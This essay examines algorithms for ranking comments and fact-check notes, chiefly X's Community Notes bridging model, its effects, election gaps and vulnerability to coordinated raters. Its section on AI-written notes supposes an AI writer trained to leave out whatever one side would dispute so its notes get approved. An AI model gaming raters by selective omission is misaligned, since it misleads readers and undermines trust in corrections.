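Once commenters learn which qualities raise a comment's rank, they can add them. The second writer could replace "Nonsense" with "I understand the concern" and rank higher, and the thread would be more pleasant. Imitating respect is often close enough to being respectful, but imitating reasoning is worse because a comment can have the form of an argument without containing a sound reason.

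Language models produce many of these forms by default. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared long arguments by people and by language models. In one comparison, the models followed a concession with a proposal about twice as often as people did, although in another the difference was slight. This pattern is close to what several definitions of "constructive" require. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) applied Jigsaw's attributes to chatbot answers and found that reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of high ratings from users. Developers who train models on ratings like these may also be teaching them to write comments that score well.

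Quality scores may not distinguish a discussion among people from a simulation of one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models averaged 2.94 on *AQuA*'s scale from 0 to 4, against 2.98 for people in Europolis, a European citizens' deliberation. The models' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 compared with 0.43. If someone flooded a news site with generated comments, a ranking based on these scores would probably not place them below readers' own comments.

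Scoring a post by its replies makes constructive qualities harder to imitate, since the writer doesn't control the replies. Seckin, Truong and colleagues built models to identify posts that are controversial but still draw respectful responses. They found that this property differs from low toxicity, so a polite post can still draw hostile replies. But some people attract abuse whatever they write, and a ranking that favoured posts with respectful replies would push their comments down because of how others treat them.

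## Ranking by agreement between opposing groups

Some readers can check the ambulance times in the blunt comment, which a classifier can't do. If people on both sides of the clinic vote confirm the figures, the editors have evidence of accuracy that they couldn't get from the comment's wording. Systems based on this idea judge a text by who approves of it.

A plain count of votes would favour whichever side has more readers. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a signal called diverse approval, which is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. One reason to value it is that people may reconsider a view when someone they normally side with rejects it. Ranking by diverse approval is a form of bridging-based ranking. It relies on people's reactions rather than a model that understands the text, so it could work in languages that toxicity filters handle badly. But Ovadya and Thorburn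 caution that there is limited evidence that diverse approval increases understanding between groups.

### How Community Notes began

X's Community Notes is the best-known system of this kind. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, other contributors rate those notes, and an algorithm selects which notes everyone sees. Twitter, as X was then called, launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes.

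*The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, says the team wanted to address two problems with fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers often took days to check a claim and could cover only a few, and many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. The pilot began with 500 contributors and required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A group that made up enough of a note's raters could meet that requirement without persuading anyone else. The team tried several alternatives, including variants of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, and chose the bridging algorithm because it did best in their tests.

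The team also had to decide what contributors' ratings should measure, and chose helpfulness. Coleman argues that a correct note does little good if half its readers dismiss it as biased, and that it may even reduce trust in other notes. Baxter expects accuracy to follow anyway, because political opponents tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. The system therefore favors notes that both sides find helpful and relies on this tendency to keep them accurate.

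To join Community Notes, a person needs an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They can write them once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful" (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025).

### The model

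Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm. It codes "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and a later option, "somewhat helpful", counts as 0.5. It then predicts every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Global mean | How readily contributors as a whole call notes helpful |
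| Rater intercept | How much more generous or strict this rater is than others |
| Note intercept | How helpful people find the note once viewpoint and generosity are accounted for |
| Rater factor | Where the rater sits on a line of viewpoints |
| Note factor | Which end of that line the note appeals to, and how strongly |

The model predicts a higher rating when the rater's factor and the note's factor have the same sign, because their product is positive, and a lower rating when the signs differ. Streaming services use the same mathematics to recommend films like those each customer already enjoys. Community Notes instead uses the product to identify partisan approval and set it aside, then publishes notes based on the intercept that remains.

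The algorithm uses past ratings to place raters on a line, with people who rate notes alike close together, without being told who is on the left or the right. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that which end of the line gets positive numbers is arbitrary. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research covering 13 countries in which positions on the line matched independent measures of left and right.

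To fit the model, the computer adjusts all these numbers together until the following total is as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The global mean counts as one of the intercepts. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The other two are penalties that keep the numbers close to zero unless the ratings clearly support other values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains as much approval as it can by viewpoint before attributing it to the note itself.

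### Two notes compared

Suppose every rater has a position of either −1 or +1, the global mean is 0.5, all rater intercepts are zero, and there are no penalties. Note A gets a 1 from 96 raters at +1 and a 0 from 4 raters at −1. Note B's ratings average 0.95 on each side.

Write *i* for the note intercept and *f* for the note factor. Note A's ratings require:

0.5 + *i* + *f* = 1 and 0.5 + *i* − *f* = 0

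The only solution is *i* = 0 and *f* = 0.5. For Note B, both equations equal 0.95, so *f* = 0 and *i* = 0.45.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average among raters at +1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average among raters at −1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Raw average of all ratings | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Size of note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0 | 0.45 |

Under the old 84% rule, both notes would qualify, and Note A would rank slightly higher. The bridging algorithm publishes notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, so only Note B would appear.

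In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' averages, minus 0.5. Each side counts equally however many raters it has, so four people can block a note that 96 others want. If three of those four had found Note A helpful, its intercept would have been 0.375, still just short of the threshold.

The penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated the note. Suppose 100 raters at +1 call a note helpful and nobody at −1 has seen it. The ratings determine only the sum of *i* and *f*, which is 0.5, so the note could be excellent or merely partisan. The solution with the smallest total penalty assigns five sixths of that 0.5 to the factor and one sixth, about 0.08, to the intercept, so the note stays unpublished until people on the other side rate it.

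### From a high intercept to a published note

In the 2022 version, the algorithm considered only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. It fitted the model once and gave each note a provisional verdict. It then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time, and raters whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half the raters and ratings. The algorithm fitted the model again on the rest, published notes with an intercept of 0.40 or more, and marked those at −0.08 or below as not helpful. Notes in between needed more ratings.

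X has since added many rules to this. Stewart and colleagues describe separate models for countries where the programme is new, for communities that don't use English, and for certain topics. Andreou and Sirivianos list a requirement that the note factor have an absolute value below 0.5, which Note A would also fail. Even a note that qualifies has to wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, according to X's documentation from March 2025. If a second model predicts that the note will lose its status, the wait can last up to three hours. Contributors can also tag a note as incorrect. If raters who are predicted not to use this tag do so unusually often, the note has to meet a higher threshold (X, 2025). Most verdicts become final after two weeks.

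Despite the many additions, the note intercept from the original equation still largely predicts which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to public data, and their intercepts separated published notes from those X had marked as not helpful almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. Separating published notes from all others, including those still waiting for ratings, was harder, with an AUC of 0.880. Andreou and Sirivianos argue, however, that placing viewpoints on a single line misses a second kind of disagreement.

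### What notes do to readers

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors, showing some a potentially misleading tweet on its own and others the same tweet with a note. In April 2022, people who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and 44% strongly disagreed, compared with 29% of those who saw no note. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

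A survey in December 2021 had compared the new algorithm with the old 84% rule. Notes chosen by the new algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, and notes chosen by the old rule by 22%. But the survey covered only 38 notes, and Twitter used it to choose its algorithm, so some of the new algorithm's lead was probably due to luck. The 26% reduction in the April survey is therefore a safer estimate of the notes' effect. That survey included only notes that the new algorithm scored highly, so it can't be used to confirm how much better they were than the old rule's choices.

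Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the algorithm's notes helpful. In the December survey, the new algorithm improved on the alternatives by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The bridging rule therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between the parties, but it remained large.

The results also depended on what people were asked. Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, but didn't significantly change how accurate they rated the tweet. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. If Twitter had measured only perceived accuracy, it might have concluded that the notes didn't work.

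Twitter also ran an experiment on the live site, randomly showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. People who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Later research on X, cited in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), also found that when posts have a displayed note, they get fewer reposts and their writers are more likely to delete them. The notes arrive late, on average 26 hours after the post.

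### Accuracy and trust

Some evidence supports Baxter's expectation that agreement leads to accuracy. Stewart and colleagues cite research suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some subject areas. Small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people can also predict fairly well what most fact-checkers will say about a headline. The second finding is limited evidence for Community Notes, because researchers recruited those groups and assigned them headlines, whereas Community Notes contributors choose which posts to annotate and which notes to rate.

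Contributors also draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. In research that Stewart and colleagues review, at least 5% of all English-language notes linked to a fact-checking organisation, and 7% of the published ones did. Another report found that 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of notes overall. So when notes agree with fact-checkers, the contributors may have read the fact-check first. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its paid fact-checkers in the United States with a crowd system. If some of those fact-checking organisations close, contributors will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

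Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people of both parties trust notes more than labels written by a platform. De et al. (2024) report that people also tend to trust notes more than warnings from outside fact-checkers. The bridging rule may explain only part of this trust. A note explains what is wrong with a specific post and cites a source, while a typical warning label only marks the content as disputed. Coleman recalls that people across the political spectrum praised the specific wording and the sources in early mock-ups, before the algorithm existed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people identical text and varying only what they are told about how it was selected.

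### Before and after March 2022

Rewarding agreement between opposing groups might also change how contributors behave. Twitter replaced the 84% rule on February 28, 2022, and told contributors in a banner that majority rule no longer decided a note's status. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes and ratings from the eight months before the change with those from the seven months after.

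Under the old rule, contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two distinct camps. After the change, the split became less distinct for both contributors and notes. Bertani and colleagues also mapped who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably, a method that doesn't depend on the model's estimates. Their score for how cleanly contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors disapproved of each other's notes more often, but their disapproval followed the division between the two groups less closely.

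The extra disapproval may be partly because contributors have to earn the right to write notes by rating existing ones. Spotting a flaw in a note takes less effort than checking that its sources support it, so rating notes "not helpful" may be the quickest way to qualify.

The evidence that notes improved is weak. Average note intercepts hardly changed. Bertani and colleagues also had outside evaluators judge 80 randomly chosen notes from each period, with ten people rating each note. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. The samples were drawn from everything contributors had written, so the comparison doesn't test whether the new algorithm chose better notes to display.

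A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the new rule, because no similar group of contributors kept the old one. The number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods, so Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who were active in both. The camps still became less distinct, though by a smaller amount. That check can't account for events that affected everyone, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine four days before the change. Posts about the war may have divided American raters differently from posts about vaccines or elections. The gradual decline over the following months could reflect contributors slowly adapting to a new incentive or a change in what people were arguing about.

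### Other ways to find common ground

Polis, open-source software for public consultations, applies a similar idea to opinions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Ovadya and Thorburn explain that Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and then sorts them into two to five groups. Polis highlights statements with high group-informed consensus, meaning agreement across the groups. Taiwan's government has used Polis in consultations on digital policy.

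Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement gives a simple score of this kind. Note A, with one group at 1 and the other at 0, would get 0, and Note B would get 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. This score and the note intercept differ when support is moderate. In the simplified example, a text with 100% approval on one side and 50% on the other has a note intercept of 0.25, as does a text with 75% approval on both sides. Multiplication gives the first text 0.50 and the second 0.56, so it favours even support.

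Polis has to divide people into groups, and someone near a boundary could end up in either group. Community Notes avoids this by placing each person at a point along a line. But organisers and participants can see what each Polis group believes, which is harder with a million raters spread along a line.

Polis may suit the imaginary news site better than the Community Notes model, which needs people who have rated many texts. Even after Twitter removed the least active raters from its pilot data, half of the remaining notes had ten ratings or fewer, and most of the site's 100,000 monthly comments would get even fewer. With Polis, the editors could open a single consultation on the clinic. A statement such as "The county should pay for a shuttle" might win support both from people who want the clinic open and from people who want lower taxes, and the editors could put it at the top of the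 page.

Goyal and colleagues propose a model that needs fewer ratings. The current model gives all raters equal influence on a note's intercept after accounting for their viewpoints, although some rate carelessly. The proposed model estimates each note's quality from everyone's ratings, learns how closely each rater follows those estimates, and gives more weight to those who follow them closely. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that the model reaches with many ratings, so the test doesn't show that the faster method's verdicts are more correct.

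### X's pilot for ordinary posts

In June 2025, X began testing whether the same approach could find ordinary posts that both sides like. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* reports that X selected a small number of Community Notes users in the United States, some for their range of viewpoints and others at random. X used early likes to choose posts, then asked these users to rate them and give reasons, such as that a post was funny or brought people together on a divisive subject. Coleman told Axios that the pilot "has potential to change the world" and could build momentum behind opinions that many people share.

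In the first version, the ratings did not affect how many people saw a post, although X said they might later help spotlight posts liked by people who normally disagree, according to Social Media Today. On July 24, X announced that posts with good enough ratings would next carry a label telling other people in the pilot that users with different perspectives seemed to like them, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. X called the algorithm very basic and planned to expand the test gradually, but it is unclear whether it did.

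Contributors rate a note on how well it serves its purpose, but people in this pilot can like an ordinary post for any reason. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that diverse approval could encourage shallow content such as cat memes. Asking users for their reasons may help X distinguish a joke that everyone enjoys from a proposal that both sides could accept.

### Predicted approval and notes written by AI

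People take time to rate a text, so a model can predict their ratings instead. De et al. developed a system in which a language model reads a post and its existing notes and drafts many new versions, called Supernotes. Another model predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate each draft, and the Community Notes algorithm combines these predictions as if they were real ratings. The system discards drafts that violate principles of good fact-checking and keeps the highest-scoring draft that remains.

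A simpler method is to ask a language model whether supporters of both parties would approve of a post. Researchers have since tested such predictions in people's feeds. The model can predict approval before anyone has read the post, but a model that learned from past disagreements may be wrong about a new one. People might divide over the clinic, for example, by distance from the hospital instead of by party.

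Since late 2025, X has let developers connect AI accounts that look for misleading posts and propose notes, but people still rate these notes as they do any others, according to R Street, a think tank. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18% became public, more than double the rate for notes by people. AI must therefore have written at least 14% of all the notes that became public.

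AI writers may have been better at producing the neutral, well-sourced text that both sides accept. They may also have had easier posts. X at first let them propose notes only on posts where users had asked for one, and later let the best performers choose from a wider range of posts. A fair comparison would need notes by people and by AI on the same posts.

The AI share has grown quickly. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* put it at about 23% of helpful notes over one week, with peaks of 31%. X has also introduced collaborative notes, in which an AI drafts a note when a user requests one, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

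Meta, whose system uses X's open-source technology, states in *Community Notes* that it "does not decide what gets rated or written". But a company that runs such a system still decides how much agreement a note needs and who may submit one, including whether AI writers may. X publishes its algorithm and the data behind it so that anyone can audit them, but developers can use the same data to train an AI writer to predict what raters on both sides will accept. Such a writer could learn to make its notes more accurate, or to leave out whatever one side would dispute.

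## What ranking by agreement leaves out

Writers can often get both sides to support a note by leaving out whatever one side disputes. This doesn't work if the disputed claim is the one the note corrects. If half the raters believe that an election was stolen, a note explaining that it wasn't is unlikely to be published, however good its evidence.

A note may go unpublished even with substantial support on both sides. In the simplified two-sided example, the two sides' approval rates must add up to at least 180% for a note to reach the publication threshold. If everyone on one side finds the note helpful, at least 80% of the other side must agree.

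### Notes about elections

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. Of the notes flagging a post as misleading, X published about 12% and marked 3% as not helpful. The other 85% never got a verdict.

Election notes did worse than average in all four elections they examined. The figures cover the period from a month before each vote to a week after it:

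| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X published 39% of notes that reported scams, fraud or impersonation, which people of all political views want to avoid.

A low publication rate doesn't prove that X withheld good notes, because elections may also attract more bad ones. *The trust-consensus paradox* (2025) offers some evidence that it did. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, who work for ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two. The posts left without a note included selectively edited footage of Donald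 Trump and false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is small, and heavily rated notes may be unusually contentious, so the review can't show how often X withholds accurate notes.

Posts by prominent politicians and divisive figures also rarely get a published note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at posts for which contributors had proposed notes, and found that a note was published on 3% of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. These figures may be too low, because the analysis covered only posts that were still online, and people are more likely to delete a post once a note appears on it.

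### The case for silence

The people who built Community Notes intended it to work this way. Interviewed alongside colleagues, Baxter argues that if people who usually disagree can't agree on a note, it probably has limited power to change minds, though a better one might succeed. In a conversation published by TED (2026), Baxter also says polarisation helps, because on a divisive topic some raters are predisposed to reject a note and will check its sources closely before approving it.

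De la Fuente and colleagues share Coleman's worry about losing readers' trust, which they think could fall if notes appeared more often on contentious posts. X could test this by lowering the threshold for a random group of users and asking them later how much they trust notes.

Coleman also says that most notes already deal with polarising political topics, which is truer of proposed notes than of published ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified 65% of the posts with proposed notes as political. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted about 27,000 notes by subject, focusing on those X had published, and found that 22% concerned politics and conflict and about half concerned soft news such as entertainment. Published notes on conspiracy theories mostly addressed fringe beliefs such as a flat earth rather than politically important ones such as election denial. The two studies used different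 categories, so the gap between 65% and 22% doesn't measure how many political notes X withheld.

The absence of a note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Someone who often sees notes under scams and fake photographs could similarly assume that an election claim without a note has been checked and found accurate.

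Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that crowds and professional fact-checkers could complement each other, with professionals covering claims that raters can't agree on. They also point out that X decides how much polarising content goes without a note, because it sets the publication threshold and the penalties in the model.

### A second axis of disagreement

The Community Notes model places every rater on one line, which in the United States runs roughly from left to right. But two people with the same politics may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings and giving each rater and note a position on two axes.

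A model with more numbers to adjust will always fit the data it was trained on better, so the researchers also hid some ratings and had the model predict them. This test used a later and smaller release of the data. Adding a second axis reduced the prediction error by 6%, and adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. The second axis no longer helped when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, so it seems to describe a real pattern in how people rate.

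The meaning of that pattern is less certain. Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from the centre of the second axis, while notes about immigration lie close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the axis as trust in institutions, but they had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and they warn that the axis may partly reflect region or language. They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on these topics, which suggests that a second viewpoint carries over from one subject to another, but the test couldn't establish that this viewpoint is trust in institutions.

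They then selected, from notes with at least 100 ratings, the 20% that divided raters least by politics. Within that group, X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the centre of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it.

A note that X withholds despite support from both Democrats and Republicans may still divide raters by whether they trust institutions. If 90% of raters who trust institutions find a note helpful, along with 30% of those who don't, and each party contains equal numbers of both, approval is 60% in each party. In the simplified example, this gives a note intercept of 0.1, well below the 0.40 needed for publication. Adding the second axis would show where the support came from, but the intercept would still be 0.1.

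Andreou and Sirivianos found the same thing in the real data. The unpublished notes had low intercepts whether the model used one axis or two, so adding a second axis without changing the publication rule wouldn't get them published. Some of these notes may be less helpful. X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive. That choice depends on which disagreements a note ought to overcome, so it can't be settled by improving the statistical model.

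A shortage of raters can also keep notes from appearing. X published 7.8% of Greek-script notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. But a typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, versus 37 worldwide. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this difference, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore address the cause, while a lower threshold would make it easier for a small organised group to get its notes published.

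### Controversial topics in a feed

When Community Notes contributors can't agree on a note, the original post stays where it is without a correction. In a feed that ranks posts by agreement, the post itself may drop out of sight. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied this effect in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. Simple bridging raised the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking but also pushed down links about controversial topics.

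Ranking by agreement can make a whole subject less visible even if it favours neither political side. A careful article about abortion, for example, may have to compete with a recipe that nobody objects to.

Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account if a platform wants to keep controversial subjects represented. Suppose the highest-scoring comment about the clinic on the imaginary news site has a bridging score of 0.3, while a dozen comments about the county fair score above 0.6. If the front page shows the ten highest-scoring comments overall, none will be about the clinic. The editors could instead rank each topic separately and reserve five places for the clinic. They would then have to decide how many places to give each topic, and whether the clinic and the county's taxes are one topic or two.

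One ranking system tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) partly follows this approach. It replaced posts about political and social issues only with other posts about such issues. It chose replacements that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. This kept politics in the feed, but the system could still replace a post about abortion with one about a less divisive issue. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions.

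### Busy raters and organised opposition

Ranking by agreement also depends on who rates. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, studied 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. They inferred each rater's politics from how that person rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. By this measure, the most active raters were also the most polarised.

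Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings of the ten most active raters to measure their influence. Of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for publication, 4,587 (3%) no longer did. The ten had supplied an unusually large number of ratings, so some of these notes may have failed because they had fewer ratings, regardless of the missing raters' politics. The result shows that a few people can affect thousands of notes, but not that their influence made the published notes worse.

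People can also use that influence deliberately. The bridging rule makes it difficult for one side to force a note through, but easier to block one. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) by running X's public code on simulated ratings. They had assigned each note its true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

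Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm typically left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. This suggests that much of the problem comes from too few ratings per note, although the notes in the smaller test also varied less in helpfulness.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful if the notes leaned towards one side. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

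X filters out raters who often disagree with final verdicts, but a large enough group of raters can change those verdicts. The filter then no longer flags the group as unreliable.

An attack on all of Community Notes would need over 50,000 accounts, or 5% of its more than one million raters. TED's conversation describes other defences, including verifying phone numbers, treating people with nearly identical rating histories as one person, and comparing volunteers' ratings with those of randomly chosen raters. Baxter also says that incorrect notes are self-correcting, because they attract attention and people rate them down. This process can't help an accurate note that never appears, since most users don't know it exists.

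The evidence from X is less alarming than the simulations. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign governments had manipulated the system effectively. They did find influencers asking followers to vote down individual notes, which requires far fewer people than an attack on the whole system. One influencer, with more than 100,000 followers, had claimed in a post that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event". Within an hour of the influencer's appeal, the note under the post received a surge of unhelpful ratings and disappeared. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though some raters may have had other reasons to reject the note.

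### Pressure on the minority

X also gives honest raters a reason to go along with the majority. Since September 2022, contributors have had to earn points before they can write notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual verdict and lose points when they don't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages people to predict the verdict instead of giving their own opinion.

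After the change, the share of raters in the smaller of the two viewpoint camps fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre on average. Raters in the smaller camp also began to avoid contentious subjects, and the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. If the people most likely to object stay away, agreement among the rest is weaker evidence that a note is fair.

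The comparison can't show that the points system caused these changes, because at about the same time Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note and was expanding the programme across the United States. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that people who had experienced the change shifted more than newcomers did, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Bertani and colleagues had found that the camps became less distinct after Twitter introduced the bridging rule earlier that year. A hopeful reading is that people learned to value notes the other side could accept. Alimohammadi and colleagues read a similar trend as people hiding their disagreement. The two are hard to tell apart from ratings alone, because someone who has changed their mind and someone who wants to earn points may click the same button.

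Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating with the usual Community Notes model and measures how widely a person's ratings scatter around these predictions. It gives more weight to people whose ratings scatter less, so a rater with a variance of 0.04 would count four times as much as one with a variance of 0.16. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence if their disagreement is predictable.

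This method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by about 6% on later data. But someone who always votes with their party is also predictable, so consistency doesn't guarantee careful judgment.

### Guaranteeing places for large groups

Counting raters differently doesn't help a group whose favourite comments the other side will always reject. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a condition called justified representation, from the theory of electing committees.

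Suppose a site has *n* readers and room to highlight *k* comments. A group of at least *n*/*k* readers deserves a place if they all approve of the same comment. Justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group approves of a highlighted comment. The site can still use any score to choose among the sets of comments that meet this condition.

Suppose the news site has 30 readers and highlights ten comments about the clinic. A group then needs three members. Ten readers want to keep the clinic, ten want to close it and lower taxes, and ten want to replace it with a mobile clinic. Each group unanimously likes one forceful comment that everyone else rejects. For the first group, it is the dialysis comment. Two readers in each group also approve of the same ten courteous comments.

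The site scores each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. The courteous comments score 20% and the forceful ones 0%, so the courteous comments take all ten places. Only six of the 30 readers see anything they approve of. The other eight supporters of the clinic all like the dialysis comment. Justified representation applies to any group of three or more readers who like the same comment, so the list violates it. The same is true of the eight readers left out in each of the other groups.

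The site can fix this by replacing three courteous comments with the three forceful ones. All 30 readers then see at least one comment they approve of. The list's total bridging score falls from 2.0 to 1.4, so the original list scored 1.43 times as high. Revel and colleagues call this ratio the price of justified representation. They prove that if a list has *k* places and readers fall into fewer than *k* groups, each with a comment that all its members like, the ratio is at most *k*/(*k* − *g*), where *g* is the number of groups. This example has ten places and three groups, so it reaches the maximum of 10/7, or 1.43. If readers don't form groups like these, the ratio for a bridging score can be as high as *k*.

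Revel and colleagues tested the idea on answers to ten questions about campus protests, collected in two online sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question, they selected eight comments using three different scores, with and without justified representation:

| Score used for ranking | Participants with no comment they approve of | The same, with justified representation | Price |
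|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Average of Jigsaw's seven bridging attributes | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A score ratio of 1.06 means the unrestricted list scored 6% higher than the restricted one. The differences in score were small partly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the condition.

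Surprisingly, the lists based on Jigsaw's attributes already met the condition for all ten questions, while those based on diverse approval met it for only five. The attributes are scored from a comment's text alone, but the comments that scored well may have appealed to a wider range of people than those chosen to suit three political groups. The price of 1.18 in the last row is higher than necessary because Revel and colleagues used a fast approximate method that replaced some comments in the Jigsaw lists, even though those lists needed no changes.

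The participants had voted on only a small share of the comments, so the researchers used software to predict the remaining votes. Revel and colleagues suspect that these predictions favoured longer comments, which also tend to score well on Jigsaw's attributes. Nobody used the new lists in a live discussion, so the experiment can't show whether people would have felt better represented or replied differently.

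A site that adopted justified representation would still need rules for removing comments. Three of the 30 readers could approve an insult, and if they approved nothing else on the list, the site would have to include the insult. The condition also suits a list of opinions better than it suits Community Notes. Readers can benefit from seeing three views of the clinic side by side, but three conflicting notes under a false claim about an election would leave them to work out which one is right.

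## Field experiments with re-ranked feeds

A ranking that looks fair on a list of comments can still make no difference to the people who read them. To test its effect, researchers have to change what people see on the sites they already use. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out that such experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give.

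### Changing a feed inside the browser

Researchers can use a browser extension to re-rank a feed, the stream of posts that a platform selects for each user, without the platform's cooperation. An extension is a small program that people add to Chrome or another browser, and it can alter a web page before the page appears. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

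When somebody opens X, the page requests posts from X's server and receives about 35 at a time. The extension intercepts these posts and sends them to the researchers' server. There, a small classifier picks out the posts about politics, and a language model scores each of them for the quality being studied, such as hostility towards the other party. The researchers' server returns the posts in a new order, and the page displays them as if X had sent them that way.

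In the group's own experiment on X, re-ranking added about three seconds when a feed first loaded, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay. Participants in the control group, who see posts in X's order, need the same delay. Otherwise, the researchers might mistake the effect of a slow page for the effect of a ranking.

The extension receives only the posts X has already selected, so it is easier to push posts down than up. If X has chosen 35 posts that provoke people, there may be nothing calmer to put at the top, and the researchers have to bring in posts from elsewhere. The extension also doesn't change feeds in phone apps. It changes one person's feed at a time, while that person's friends and the people who write the posts behave as before.

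### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

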